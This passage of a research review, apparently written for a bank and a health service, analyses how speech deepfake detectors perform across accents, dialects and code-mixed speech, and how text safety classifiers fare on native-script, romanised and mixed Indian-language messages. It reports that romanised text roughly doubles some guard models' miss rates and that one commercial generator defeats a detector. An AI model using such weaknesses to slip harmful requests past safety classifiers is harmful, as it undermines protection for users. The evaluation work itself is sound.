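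Kumar and colleagues trained five detectors on either ASVspoof 2021 or IndieFake. Two small neural networks, LCNN and MesoNet, take hand-designed summaries of the spectrum (LFCC or MFCC) as input, while RawNet3 works on the waveform. The figures in the table are EERs.

| Detector | Trained on ASVspoof 2021, tested on In-the-Wild | Trained on ASVspoof 2021, tested on IndieFake | Trained and tested on IndieFake |
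|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC-LCNN | 23.3% | 24.4% | 11.9% |
| MFCC-LCNN | 34.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| LFCC-MesoNet | 43.9% | 50.5% | 11.6% |
| MFCC-MesoNet | 69.8% | 46.9% | 19.7% |
| RawNet3 | 49.7% | 40.2% | 6.1% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that IndieFake is harder than In-the-Wild, the collection of public figures speaking English. All five detectors were less accurate on IndieFake, but only three had a higher EER, and the average EER was lower (40% against 44%). LFCC-LCNN's accuracy fell from 76% on In-the-Wild to 46% on IndieFake, although its EERs on the two datasets were nearly equal. A shift in scores could explain this, but accuracy does not show whether the errors were on real Indian speakers or on clones.

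The two datasets also differ in speakers, recordings and generators, so even a consistent difference in results would not show the effect of accent alone. Training on IndieFake clearly improved results on new speakers from the same dataset, but the real clips in that test came from only six people, and one woman supplied a third of those clips.

### Are newer detectors any better?

Apparently, nobody has published a comparable accent test of a current detector. Recent fairness evaluations cover other characteristics. El Kheir and colleagues compared results by audio quality, gender and language, and Staněk and colleagues by sex, age and language.

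FairVoice, a method for making detectors fairer, may come closest. Fursule and colleagues say it fine-tunes AASIST, RawNet2 and a version of TSSDNet, all older designs, but they do not report its results by accent. In an earlier paper, they cite a study of bias by gender, age, accent and language, but report only a finding about gender.

*Towards green and inclusive speech processing* (2026), an IIIT-Delhi thesis by Sharma, lead author of *IndicSynth*, mentions accent bias in its subtitle. The abstract describes work on bias between languages but doesn't mention testing detectors on different English accents.

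In *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026) audited 39 datasets and found too little demographic information to assess fairness properly, so a bank that wants to know how a current detector performs on Indian speakers of English will probably have to record them itself.

### Accents in synthetic voices

Speech generators reproduce some accents less faithfully than others. Michel and colleagues played ready-made voices from two services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, to 250 people whose accent matched the label on the voice. Listeners agreed with the "American" label at least 98% of the time for both services. They agreed with the "Indian" label 67% of the time for Speechify and 12% for ElevenLabs. Most who disagreed heard a British or American accent. The study used ElevenLabs' default model from 2024, so newer voices may be better.

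Listeners' ratings of naturalness and intelligibility did not differ significantly between the Indian voices and those with other accents. However, a recognisable Indian accent may not suit every Indian speaker. One interviewee found a voice assistant's accent "extremely typical" of an Indian person but nothing like their own.

A poorly rendered accent can give a fake away, at least in Brazilian Portuguese. Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026), in *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*, compared 364 real speakers with 57 synthetic voices from eight providers. They looked at sounds that vary by region, such as *r* at the end of a syllable, and measured how consistently each voice pronounced them within an utterance:

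H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of pronunciation k. H is 0 if the voice always uses the same pronunciation and 1 if it uses two equally often. The synthetic voices switched pronunciations significantly more than people did for *r* and for *d* and *t*, but not for *s*. Leite and colleagues attribute this to the generators learning from many regional accents at once and blending them.

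A classifier using 46 features of such sounds, combined over 50 utterances per voice, had an EER of 3.3%. One using features from the self-supervised model XLS-R had an EER of 1.8%. Combining both gave 1.5%, but this gain was well within the variation between test rounds, so much of the accent information may duplicate what XLS-R already captures. The bank would also rarely have 50 utterances from one call.

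The cue was also much weaker for cloned voices, which are the bank's main concern. On a dataset of only clones, the 46 features alone gave an EER of 37.3%. Leite and colleagues suggest that a clone's accent is more consistent because it follows the regional pronunciation of the person it copies.

Clones do not always keep the speaker's accent. Michel and colleagues cloned the voices of 26 interviewees, and eight of them, including two with Indian accents, felt that Speechify had neutralised their accent. In a separate survey, listeners' ratings of how well clones reproduced the original accent averaged 69% for Speechify and 78.5% for ElevenLabs. Ratings were similar for all five accents, which suggests that an Indian accent in English is not especially difficult for these services to clone.

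Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, found signs that voice cloning weakens accents in Mandarin. They cloned the voices of 20 speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with standard accents. Listeners rated the accented speakers' clones as less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speech. A softened accent would explain both results, although the two groups' recordings came from different collections.

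Yang and colleagues found no such difference between the groups in five speaker recognition networks after accounting for how much each person's real speech varied. A bank's speaker verification system might therefore not detect that a clone had lost some of the customer's accent.

Neither Michel and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran a synthetic speech detector on their clones, so the effect of a softened accent on detection is unknown. It could make the fraud harder to catch if the detector scores real South Asian speech as more synthetic, as Wav2Vec2-AASIST did, because a clone with a more American accent might then get a lower score than the customer's real voice. But a detector trained on unnatural mixes of pronunciations might catch the same clone more easily. The bank could find out by making matched pairs for Indian speakers, asking listeners how much of the accent each clone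 had lost, and checking whether the detector misses more of the clones that lost the most.

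## Regional dialects and code-mixed speech

A caller in Pune might tell her bank "Majha account block jhala aahe" (my account has been blocked), a Marathi sentence with two English words. A caller from eastern Maharashtra might use a regional dialect. A test that uses only standard Marathi sentences would miss both kinds of variation.

### What changes when a speaker switches language

When a speaker switches from Marathi to English, their sounds, timing and pitch can change, by an amount that depends on the person. Some people pronounce *account* almost as a Marathi word, with a full first vowel and the tongue curled back for the final *t*. Others shorten the first vowel and sound closer to English, which makes the switch more abrupt.

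*Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models* (2026) identifies features in a pretrained speech encoder that respond differently to two languages, then uses them to predict whether a recording switches between the languages. Many synthetic speech detectors use similar encoders, so a switch could also affect their scores.

Code-mixing could make cloned speech easier or harder to detect. A generator may leave extra traces where the language changes, which would help a detector. *Everyday Speech in the Indian Subcontinent* (2024) makes a single-language generator read code-mixed text, and has to substitute other sounds for any missing from its table of Indian speech sounds. In *Improving Code-Switching ASR with Code-Mixing Guided Synthetic Speech*, Yeo, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a generator on Mandarin-English conversations. In one example,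 it spoke the English words "too long" so poorly that a speech recogniser transcribed them as "two" and the Mandarin word for dragon, *lóng*. After they trained the generator further, rewarding the right balance of languages, the recogniser transcribed the phrase correctly, so better generators may not leave this trace.

Alternatively, the detector may treat the switch itself as a trace of synthesis. If each training clip contained only one language, the detector was not trained on real recordings in which the sounds change partway through. It might give that stretch a higher score, as some detectors did with splices in real podcast speech, which would raise the false positive rate for bona fide code-mixed speech.

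Both effects could occur in the same detector. They would push its equal error rate (EER) in opposite directions, so an unchanged EER would not show that switching is harmless.

### Vietnamese dialects

*VIETPRISM* (Hoang and Le, 2026) tested detectors on both dialects and code-mixing. Its dataset, VietPrism, has 993 hours of real speech by 1,262 people from 8,388 YouTube videos. The speakers fall into five dialect groups, and 47% of the speech by duration mixes Vietnamese with English. The team cloned the voices with one commercial generator (MiniMax) and three open-source ones (OmniVoice, Higgs Audio v3 and VoxCPM2). Each synthetic clip has the same speaker and words as a real one.

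The recording conditions match less closely. Hoang and Le ran the real recordings through noise-removal software, which can leave its own traces. On a five-point naturalness scale, the real clips averaged 2.88 and MiniMax's clips 2.93.

They tested two versions of a detector called DF-Arena and three AntiDeepfake detectors, which use different self-supervised speech models. All five had Vietnamese in their training data, but none was fine-tuned on VietPrism. The table gives the EERs in percent, averaged over the four generators.

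| Detector | South (547 speakers) | Southwest (30) | North (568) | Central (78) | Overseas (39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-Arena 1B | 16.6 | 28.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 26.9 |
| DF-Arena 500M | 21.0 | 33.2 | 21.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| AntiDeepfake XLS-R-2B | 13.7 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 |
| AntiDeepfake W2V2-L | 31.2 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 14.2 |
| AntiDeepfake MMS-300M | 52.3 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 48.8 |

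DF-Arena 1B had an EER 12 points higher for Southwestern speech than for Southern speech. The 4,431 real Southwestern clips come from only 30 people. If clips by the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, the Southwestern EER is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Recording conditions could explain more of the gap. Hoang and Le took at most three hours of speech from any YouTube channel, so the 7.2 hours of Southwestern speech could come from as few as three channels, each with its own microphone and room. They caution that the differences between dialects depend on the detector and may reflect recording conditions, the choice of speakers or how well the generators cover a dialect. A dialect's rarity in the dataset alone doesn't explain the differences, since Central speech makes up 2% of the hours but DF-Arena 1B did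 about as well on it as on Northern speech.

Clone quality is another possible cause. DF-Arena 1B's EER was 16.3% for clones that moderately resembled the speaker (a similarity score of 0.5 to 0.6) and 33.6% for the closest ones (0.9 or more). If the Southwestern clones resembled their speakers more closely, that would make them harder to detect. The AntiDeepfake detectors were much less sensitive to similarity.

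### The generator matters more than the dialect

The XLS-R-2B detector has similar EERs for all five groups, between 13.1% and 14.4%, but its results for each generator, also in percent, show that it does not protect them equally.

| Generator | DF-Arena 1B | DF-Arena 500M | XLS-R-2B | W2V2-L | MMS-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13.1 | 16.6 | 56.3 | 47.1 | 52.1 |
| OmniVoice | 11.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
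| Higgs Audio v3 | 12.7 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 1.4 |
| VoxCPM2 | 34.3 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

XLS-R-2B made almost no errors in separating real speech from the output of the three open-source generators, so those results could not show a dialect gap. It did worse than guessing on MiniMax, where its 56% error rate accounts for nearly all of its 14% average across the four generators. A fraudster who used MiniMax could expect to defeat it in any dialect.

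MMS-300M had an EER of 1.35% for Higgs Audio v3 and 99.99% for VoxCPM2. It gave real speech lower scores than nearly all the Higgs clips but higher scores than nearly all the VoxCPM2 clips, so reversing its scores would correct the VoxCPM2 results but make the Higgs results wrong. Its EER varied by 99 points between generators and by less than 4 between dialects. DF-Arena 1B had a clear dialect gap of 12 points, but its gap between generators was 23 points. These results fit the judgement in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) that unfamiliar generation methods are the hardest problem for detectors.

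### Vietnamese mixed with English

Code-mixing made MiniMax's clips harder to detect. In Southern and Southwestern speech, the EER for these clips was consistently higher when the speech included English, by up to 7.1 points for DF-Arena 500M. Hoang and Le did not find this effect in the open-source generators. They suggest that MiniMax, a commercial system, blends sounds more smoothly where the language switches, while the open-source generators leave detectable signs of synthesis there, but they did not test this explanation.

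The contrast between generators is some evidence that detectors do not mistake code-switching in real speech for synthesis. If they did, the real clips would score higher, and because those clips are largely the same for every generator, the EER should have risen for all four. However, extra traces of synthesis in the open-source clones could have cancelled out the increase. Separate false positive and false negative rates at a fixed threshold would show whether detectors make this mistake.

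The mixed clips are also longer than the unmixed ones, averaging about 10 seconds against 8, and may come from different speakers and videos. On average, only 2.8 of their words, or 8%, are English, so heavier mixing could have a larger effect.

### Arabic mixed with English

In VietPrism the whole clip is synthetic, but a fraudster could also change a few words of a real recording. Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built ArEnAV, a dataset of such edits, in *Tell Me Habibi, Is It Real or Fake?* They started from 8,809 YouTube videos in Modern Standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Levantine and Gulf dialects. GPT-4.1-mini changed the meaning of the transcripts, usually by replacing words with others from the same variety of Arabic, another variety or English. Voice cloning systems generated the new sentence, and the team spliced the altered part into the original audio. Other models adjusted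 the speaker's lips to match.

The dataset has 387,072 clips, with three fakes for every real one, and about a quarter of the clips contain code-mixing. The altered part of a fake lasts 0.7 seconds on average. In some fakes, only the lips or only the sound is altered.

The result closest to the bank's problem is for XLSR-Mamba, an audio-only detector. After training on ASVspoof 2019, it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 52.5%, barely better than guessing, on the test clips that remained after excluding those in which only the picture was fake. Training on ArEnAV raised the AUC to 86.3%.

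Kuckreja and colleagues say that the detector did worse on code-mixed speech than on Arabic alone, but they don't say by how much. The generators again had a large effect. XLSR-Mamba's accuracy was 95.8% for one combination of speech generator and voice converter and 19.4% for another. The team used the easiest combination only for sentences entirely in Arabic, which would make Arabic fakes look easier to detect, although that combination produced only 6% to 7% of the fakes.

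*Detecting deepfakes in the presence of code-switching* (2025), an article from MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, attributes a significant loss of performance to code-switching. But the older datasets used for comparison also differ in their generators and main language. Several detectors that examine only faces did no better than chance on ArEnAV, probably not mainly because of code-mixed speech. The paper also gives no detector results for individual Arabic dialects.

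### Real switches flagged as fake

ArEnAV provides some direct evidence that a detector can mistake a switch between languages for a fake. Kuckreja and colleagues show four real clips that BA-TFD+, an audio-visual detector, flagged at the point where the speaker mixed Arabic and English. They describe this error as frequent.

BA-TFD+ had an accuracy of 27.4% on a test set in which a quarter of the clips were real, so it must have missed most of the fakes. Unless it flagged a higher share of real clips than of fakes, its overall false positive rate was at most 5%. The rate for code-mixed clips could be higher, but the paper does not report it separately. Training on ArEnAV may have caused the detector to mistake real code-mixed speech for fakes, because some of the training fakes have an English word inserted into an Arabic sentence.

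People also had difficulty with this material. Nineteen participants, 15 of them native Arabic speakers, judged 20 clips and were right 60% of the time. When the altered word in a code-mixed sentence was English, 85% of participants missed the fake. Kuckreja and colleagues suggest that voice cloning works better in English, or that people expect a speaker's tone to change when switching languages, so the change doesn't seem suspicious. The 85% figure must be based on very few examples, since there were only 20 clips.

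### Measuring how mixed a sentence is

A test of code-mixed speech needs a measure of mixing, since one English word in 30 may affect a detector less than a switch every second. The most common measure is the Code-Mixing Index, which Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, introduced for chat messages that mixed English with Bengali or Hindi:

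CMI = 100 × (1 − max(wᵢ) / (n − u))

Here n is the number of words, u is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names, and max(wᵢ) is the number in the most common language. If n = u, the index is 0.

*Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) gives the sentence "ye ek code mixed sentence ka example hai" (this is an example of a code-mixed sentence). Four of its eight words are Hindi (*ye*, *ek*, *ka*, *hai*), four are English, and none are names, so the index is 100 × (1 − 4/8) = 50, the highest possible value for two languages.

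Another of their examples is "kal me movie dekhne ja raha hu. How are the reviews?" (I am going to see a movie tomorrow). It has six Hindi words and five English ones, so its index is 45, almost the same as the first example's. But the speaker switches language four times in the eight words of the first example and only three times in the eleven words of the second. If switches affect a detector, the test should count them too. *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora* (Gambäck and Das, 2016) proposes a later version of the index that includes switch points. With equal weight on the original index and on switches per 100 words, the two examples score 50 and 36.

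Natural speech is usually less mixed than these sentences. In *ZAEBUC-Spoken* (2024), a corpus of Arabic and English speech, 19% of utterances mix the two languages, and those average the equivalent of 20 on this scale. VietPrism's mixed clips, with 8% English words, would score about 8 on the original index.

Calculating the index requires assigning each word to a language. *Account* is English by origin, but many Marathi speakers use it as an ordinary Marathi word. Srivastava and Singh found that automatic tools give conflicting labels, and people also disagree about how mixed a sentence is. Three annotators rated the mixing in one sentence, which had an index of 0, at 0, 1 and 9 out of 10. For audio, Yeo and colleagues apply the same formula to short frames of sound instead of words, which measures the share of time the speaker spends in each language.

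### A test for Indian code-mixed speech

At least one Indian dataset offers code-mixed speech for deepfake detection. In *CoSSHI*, Trivedi, Purohit and colleagues (2025) used language models and speech generators to make a large collection of Hindi-English speech, partly for this purpose. They measured detection by precision, which depends on the share of synthetic clips, and their abstract mentions no matched single-language clips. There seems to be no comparable dataset for Tamil-English or Marathi-English speech, and no published detector test that compares dialects of an Indian language.

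A suitable test would start with natural conversations. OpenSLR's *Summary of Hindi-English and Bengali-English Data* describes 95 hours of Hindi-English and 53 hours of Bengali-English speech from tutorials, where most of the switching comes from technical terms. *HiACC* adds about five hours of Hindi-English speech from adults and children. Neither collection resembles calls to a bank, so the bank would need to make its own recordings, with consent, over its own phone line. It could take clips of equal length from each person, with and without a switch, and record the index and the number of switches for each clip.

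Conversations rarely provide the same sentence in two languages, so each person should also read matched versions.

| Version | Sentence | Index | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | Majhe khate band jhale aahe | 0 | 0 |
| Code-mixed | Majha account block jhala aahe | 40 | 2 |
| English | My account has been blocked | 0 | 0 |

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes a way to write many code-mixed Hindi-English sentences. The method keeps the grammatical words in Hindi and replaces some content words, such as nouns and verbs, with English words from a dictionary. Native speakers should check the results, because the dictionary may supply a word that nobody would use.

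Including the English version helps avoid wrongly blaming language switching for errors. Suppose the detector flags as synthetic 4% of a group's real Marathi clips, 8% of the mixed ones and 12% of the English ones. The mixed rate falls between the other two, so the detector may be reacting to the speakers' English accents rather than to the switching. A rate of 16% for the mixed clips would be evidence that switching itself causes errors.

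The bank would then clone every clip, as in the controlled test described earlier. The generators should include a commercial one and one designed for mixed speech, such as the open Hindi-English model *XTTS-v2 Hinglish (trained on 100% synthetic data)*. The spelling in the input text should stay the same throughout, since *account* in Latin letters may be pronounced differently from the same word in Devanagari.

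To find where the errors arise, the bank can adapt a measure from *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which counts a speech recogniser's mistakes within a few words of each switch between English and Yoruba. If a detector scores short stretches of sound, the bank can compare its scores near a switch with those in the rest of the clip. Higher scores near switches in real speech would mean that the detector treats switching as a sign of synthesis, while higher scores only in the clones would point to traces left by the generator.

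A dialect test needs a separate group of speakers for each dialect. For Marathi, these could come from Pune, the Konkan coast, Marathwada and Vidarbha, with Ahirani speakers labelled separately. A Hindi test should also group Bhojpuri and Rajasthani speakers separately, whom the census counts under Hindi. Each region would need about 200 speakers, as in the comparison of accents.

Interviewers should come from the same region as the speakers, because people may switch to a more standard Marathi with an outsider. Local listeners should also rate the clones, because a generator trained on standard Marathi may give a Vidarbha speaker's clone a Pune pronunciation. The detector's false negative rate for that region would then be measured on clones that might not fool the speaker's own family.

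## Text safety classifiers in native script, Roman script and mixed text

The woman in Pune typed her question about the eighth month of pregnancy in Marathi, using Latin letters. A safety classifier that works well on English could fail on her message because of the language, the script or the informal spelling. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) compared English with ten Indian languages, each in its own script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) compared the same Bangla messages in Bangla script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages.

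A classifier trained on Indian languages can score within a few points of its English result on native-script text, at least on translated tests. Romanised text is a bigger problem. Two of the three existing guard models that Kabir and colleagues tested missed about twice as many harmful messages in romanised Bangla as in Bangla script.

### Why classifiers fail outside English

The tokenizer may cause part of the trouble, since it can split Indian words into short, uninformative pieces. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency*, asked three models factual questions in 18 Indian languages. Accuracy was lower in the languages that needed more tokens, with correlations between -0.57 and -0.72. Token counts may not be the cause, since languages that need many tokens also tend to have little training text.

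In the same study, accuracy on native-script questions was up to 50 percentage points lower than in English. Putting English content words into those questions brought accuracy to within about 5 points of English, while writing the whole question in Latin letters helped much less. Familiar English words therefore seem to help a model more than a familiar alphabet does. They may help less with harmful messages, because the insult or threat may still be in the Indian language, like *suvar* in the earlier Hindi-English example.

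Romanised text also loses distinctions that the native script makes. Kabir and colleagues point out that romanised Bangla drops vowel length and writes several consonants as *s*. The model has to recognise one word in several spellings and tell it apart from other words that now look the same. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested something similar by adding random misspellings, punctuation and capital letters to messages in Singlish, Singapore's mixed English. The F1 score of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64 to 52, while that of their own classifier fell only from 87 to 86.

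Few datasets label harmful messages in Indian languages. *UnityAI-Guard* (Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues, 2025) notes that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detection service, covers only Hindi and Hindi-English among Indian languages, and that Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers only Hindi. Developers often fill the gap by translating English data. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which covers Tamil and seven other languages used in Southeast Asia, warns that translated data often leaves out local food, traditions, history and places.

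Some slurs have no English counterpart, and a word can be an insult in one language and harmless in another. Beniwal and colleagues give the example of North Indian surnames that South Indian users may read as toxic, and vice versa, so they train a separate model for each language. A shared model could block a message just because it contains someone's name.

Harm categories written for English may also fit local harms poorly. One of the sources for BanglaShield has categories for eve-teasing (street harassment of women) and hundi (an informal way of sending money outside the banks). A guard model with an English policy would have to place a question about hundi under another category, possibly financial crime.

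Adding local categories also creates disagreements over labels. In a Marathi example from IndicGuard, a request for help with an essay supporting the British Raj is labelled "unsafe" under identity hate. A history teacher might well consider the request harmless. A classifier trained on such labels may block more legitimate messages.

### IndicGuard's results in ten Indian languages

Bramhecha and colleagues took their data from a safety dataset by Nvidia. Its three parts cover general harms in English, attempts to get past safeguards in English, and culturally specific harms in Hindi. They used Google Translate to produce versions of the messages in ten Indian languages and kept the original safety labels. Each language has 25,007 training examples and 1,964 test examples. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google chat model with 4 billion parameters, to label the user's message and the chatbot's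 reply as safe or unsafe.

The baseline is the guard model from *CultureGuard* (2025), which covers a broader set of world languages. The table gives F1 scores for user messages, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes.

| Language | CultureGuard | IndicGuard, one model for all languages | IndicGuard, one model per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| Hindi | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.842 |
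| Marathi | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.851 |
| Bengali | 0.825 | 0.878 | 0.845 |
| Gujarati | 0.818 | 0.886 | 0.845 |
| Tamil | 0.818 | 0.872 | 0.836 |
| Kannada | 0.816 | 0.880 | 0.841 |
| Telugu | 0.813 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| Punjabi | 0.805 | 0.880 | 0.842 |
| Urdu | 0.802 | 0.874 | 0.836 |
| Malayalam | 0.789 | 0.874 | 0.842 |

CultureGuard's average score over the ten Indian languages is 4.5 points below its English score. The gap is 1.1 points for the shared IndicGuard model and 2.1 points for the separate models. For Tamil, the gap is 4.1 points with CultureGuard, 1.9 with the shared model and 2.8 with the separate ones. With 1,964 messages, each score is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. The test messages are translations of one another, so the differences between languages are somewhat more certain than the individual scores.

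The shared model appears to gain 3 to 4 points in most languages from training on all of them together. But an appendix lists lower scores for what seems to be the same model, such as 0.861 in English and 0.846 in Tamil. The average gap there is 1.6 points, and the largest is 3.4, in Kannada. Every version of the results shows a small gap, but it is unclear whether shared training works better than separate training.

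Culturally specific harms were harder to classify than general ones, with average scores of 0.852 and 0.867 respectively. Translation into Indian languages doesn't explain the difference, because the shared model scored lower on the cultural messages in English (0.847) than in Marathi (0.863).

The shared model scored lower in languages missing from its training data: 0.839 in Nepali, 0.829 in Assamese, 0.806 in Maithili, 0.791 in Sanskrit, 0.769 in Dogri and 0.753 in Konkani. The Konkani score is nearly 14 points below the English score, though Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss as marginal.

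F1 does not show how many harmless messages the model blocks. To measure this, Bramhecha and colleagues used XSTest, an English suite of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. They report that IndicGuard refused none of the safe prompts, but their percentages fit only if they counted 1 prompt as safe and 449 as unsafe. If the test used the standard suite, at least 63 of the 263 prompts the model flagged were safe, which would make the false positive rate at least 25%.

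### The same Bangla messages in three written forms

Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and sorted them into four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. A language model rewrote each prompt in Latin letters. A program made the code-mixed version by replacing about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones, each in its own script. The three versions of a prompt share a label, so any difference in a classifier's errors between versions must come from the written form.

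The tests covered three guard models and six general chat models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of unsafe prompts missed, then the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3%, 1.0% | 60.1%, 1.0% | 51.8%, 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7%, 2.3% | 35.2%, 2.4% | 60.4%, 5.6% |
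| IndicGuard | 30.3%, 10.6% | 32.3%, 9.9% | 62.9%, 4.7% |
| Six chat models, average | 47.0%, 0.8% | 49.1%, 2.3% | 63.4%, 1.9% |

Code-mixing raised the guard models' miss rates by only 2 to 3 points, perhaps because most of each prompt stayed in Bangla script. Writing the prompts in Latin letters raised the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard much more, including on the most dangerous requests. IndicGuard flagged 84% of the severe prompts in Bangla script and 49% in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful prompts in Latin letters, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe ones, so it was no better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones.

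Switching from Bangla script to Latin letters affected some chat models much more than others. The share of unsafe prompts missed rose from 47% to 49% for Gemma 4 and from 49% to 88% for Cohere's Command A+.

Suppose a health chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and IndicGuard makes errors at these rates. If the messages were in Bangla script, it would catch 70 of the harmful ones and block about 1,050 harmless ones. If they were in Latin letters, it would catch 37 harmful ones and block about 470 harmless ones. An operator who counted only blocked messages might think the classifier worked better on romanised text because it blocked fewer of them.

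Kabir and colleagues also trained their own small classifier, with 237 million parameters. It starts from MuRIL, a language model whose pretraining included Indian-language text paired with romanised versions. The next table shows how its F1 scores, averaged over the four levels and given in percent, depend on the written form of the training data.

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on Latin letters | Tested on code-mixed |
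|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 39.4 | 76.3 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 42.9 | 85.9 |
| All three | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |

Training on Bangla script hardly helps with romanised Bangla, and vice versa. A service whose users write in both would need to train its classifier on both. The model trained on all three forms missed 1% or less of the unsafe prompts in each form.

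That figure exaggerates the model's advantage over the guard models, because its training and test data share the same six sources and labelling rules. The paper does not report a false positive rate, but the model's other scores imply that it flagged about 17 of the 698 safe prompts in Bangla script (2.4%) and 23 in Latin letters (3.3%). These rates probably also make the model look better than it is, because 576 of the safe prompts are product complaints generated from templates, and the model got all of them right. It flagged about 14% of the other 122 safe prompts in Bangla script and 19% in Latin letters.

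Some of the "missed" prompts may also be harmless. Of the 1,351 unsafe test prompts, 520 come from XSafety, a collection that tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out that a few XSafety prompts are harmless in themselves, and they relabelled the collection before using it. Kabir and colleagues instead labelled every XSafety prompt unsafe, including the whole mental health category. This inflates the miss rates in all three forms, though it is unlikely to explain why they double in Latin letters. A classifier trained on such labels might learn to block a new mother's question about depression, so a maternal health service should be wary of using one.

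The romanised prompts came from one language model, and nobody checked them by hand. If that model spells more consistently than people do, real romanised messages could be even harder to classify.

### Translated and native test data

IndicGuard reports a small language gap on translated test messages, but the gap could be larger for real users. Machine translation produces fairly standard sentences in native script, while most of the Hindi messages in Khullar and colleagues' maternal health data were in Latin letters.

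Quality checks can also remove the hardest messages. *CultureGuard* translates each message back into English and keeps it only if the safety label is unchanged. This check would remove an insult that loses its force in Tamil. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, replaced 28 of the 720 translated prompts that its reviewers checked, and excluded any that could not be translated. Bramhecha and colleagues say they followed CultureGuard's principles when filtering, so their test may have lost similar messages.

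Training and test data from the same translator can also share that translator's habits. Kumar and colleagues trained versions of PolyGuard on either 1.47 million translated examples or 0.43 million real conversations between people and chatbots. On their translated benchmark, the larger of two versions based on the Qwen model scored 85 after training on translations and 65 after training on conversations. On a set of existing toxicity datasets, many with comments written by people, it caught 80% of harmful messages after training on translations and 82% after training on conversations. A version based on Ministral caught 77% and 86%. Training on translations therefore gave a large advantage on the translated benchmark but none on the other datasets. The conversations also covered different harms, with more sexual content, so the two training sets differed in more than translation.

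IndicGuard's results on two Bangla tests fit this pattern. Its F1 score was 0.878 on its own translated Bangla test and 0.758 on BanglaShield's Bangla-script prompts. PolyGuard, which had no Bangla training data, scored 0.774 on the same prompts. IndicGuard's 25,007 translated Bangla examples therefore gave it no overall advantage over PolyGuard, although PolyGuard is a larger model with far more training data. BanglaShield's prompts are also mostly translations, and its labels follow different rules, so the 0.12 drop in IndicGuard's score doesn't measure the effect of translation alone.

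The best native material in BanglaShield is 108 test prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The six chat models assigned the right level to only 9% of them, compared with 18% to 52% for the other unsafe sources. Most of these prompts are severe, though, and the models often made the error of rating severe prompts as merely harmful. The models' replies are more informative, because the models should refuse prompts at both levels. Other language models judged 54% of the replies to the native prompts appropriate, compared with 68% to 83% for the other sources.

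Translation can also make a gap look larger than it is. If a threat becomes harmless in translation but keeps its label, a classifier that correctly passes it is marked wrong. Kumar and colleagues asked three people per message to judge 50 English messages and their Hindi translations. The majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the same people judged both versions side by side, which encourages matching answers. Agreement between different people was much weaker, at 0.34 for the English and 0.37 for the Hindi. In either language, people could therefore dispute many of the labels in a test that has only one per message.

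*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) argues that a regional benchmark must include messages written by local speakers. The health service could use both translated messages, which allow a comparison with English on the same content, and locally written ones, which show how the classifier handles what people actually write.

### What local training data buys

Training a classifier on more languages can raise its scores without closing the gap between English and translated text. Kumar and colleagues tested one set of messages in several forms. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages but only one Indian language, Hindi, scored 87.9 in English, 83.0 in translation and 85.1 in code-mixed text. Llama Guard 3 scored 67.4, 62.2 and 66.9. PolyGuard scored 18 to 21 points higher in each form, but both classifiers scored about 5 points lower on translated messages than on English ones.

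Beniwal and colleagues built UnityAI-Guard from online text in seven Indian languages. It has 888,000 training examples and about 5,000 test examples per language, which two native speakers checked. The table gives results for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The false positive rates follow from the precision and recall that Beniwal and colleagues report.

| Language | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after | Toxic messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
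|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 73.6 | 86.0 | 18% | 9% |
| Marathi | 64.9 | 89.2 | 13% | 9% |
| Telugu | 55.4 | 87.0 | 21% | 3% |
| Urdu | 61.9 | 87.6 | 9% | 17% |
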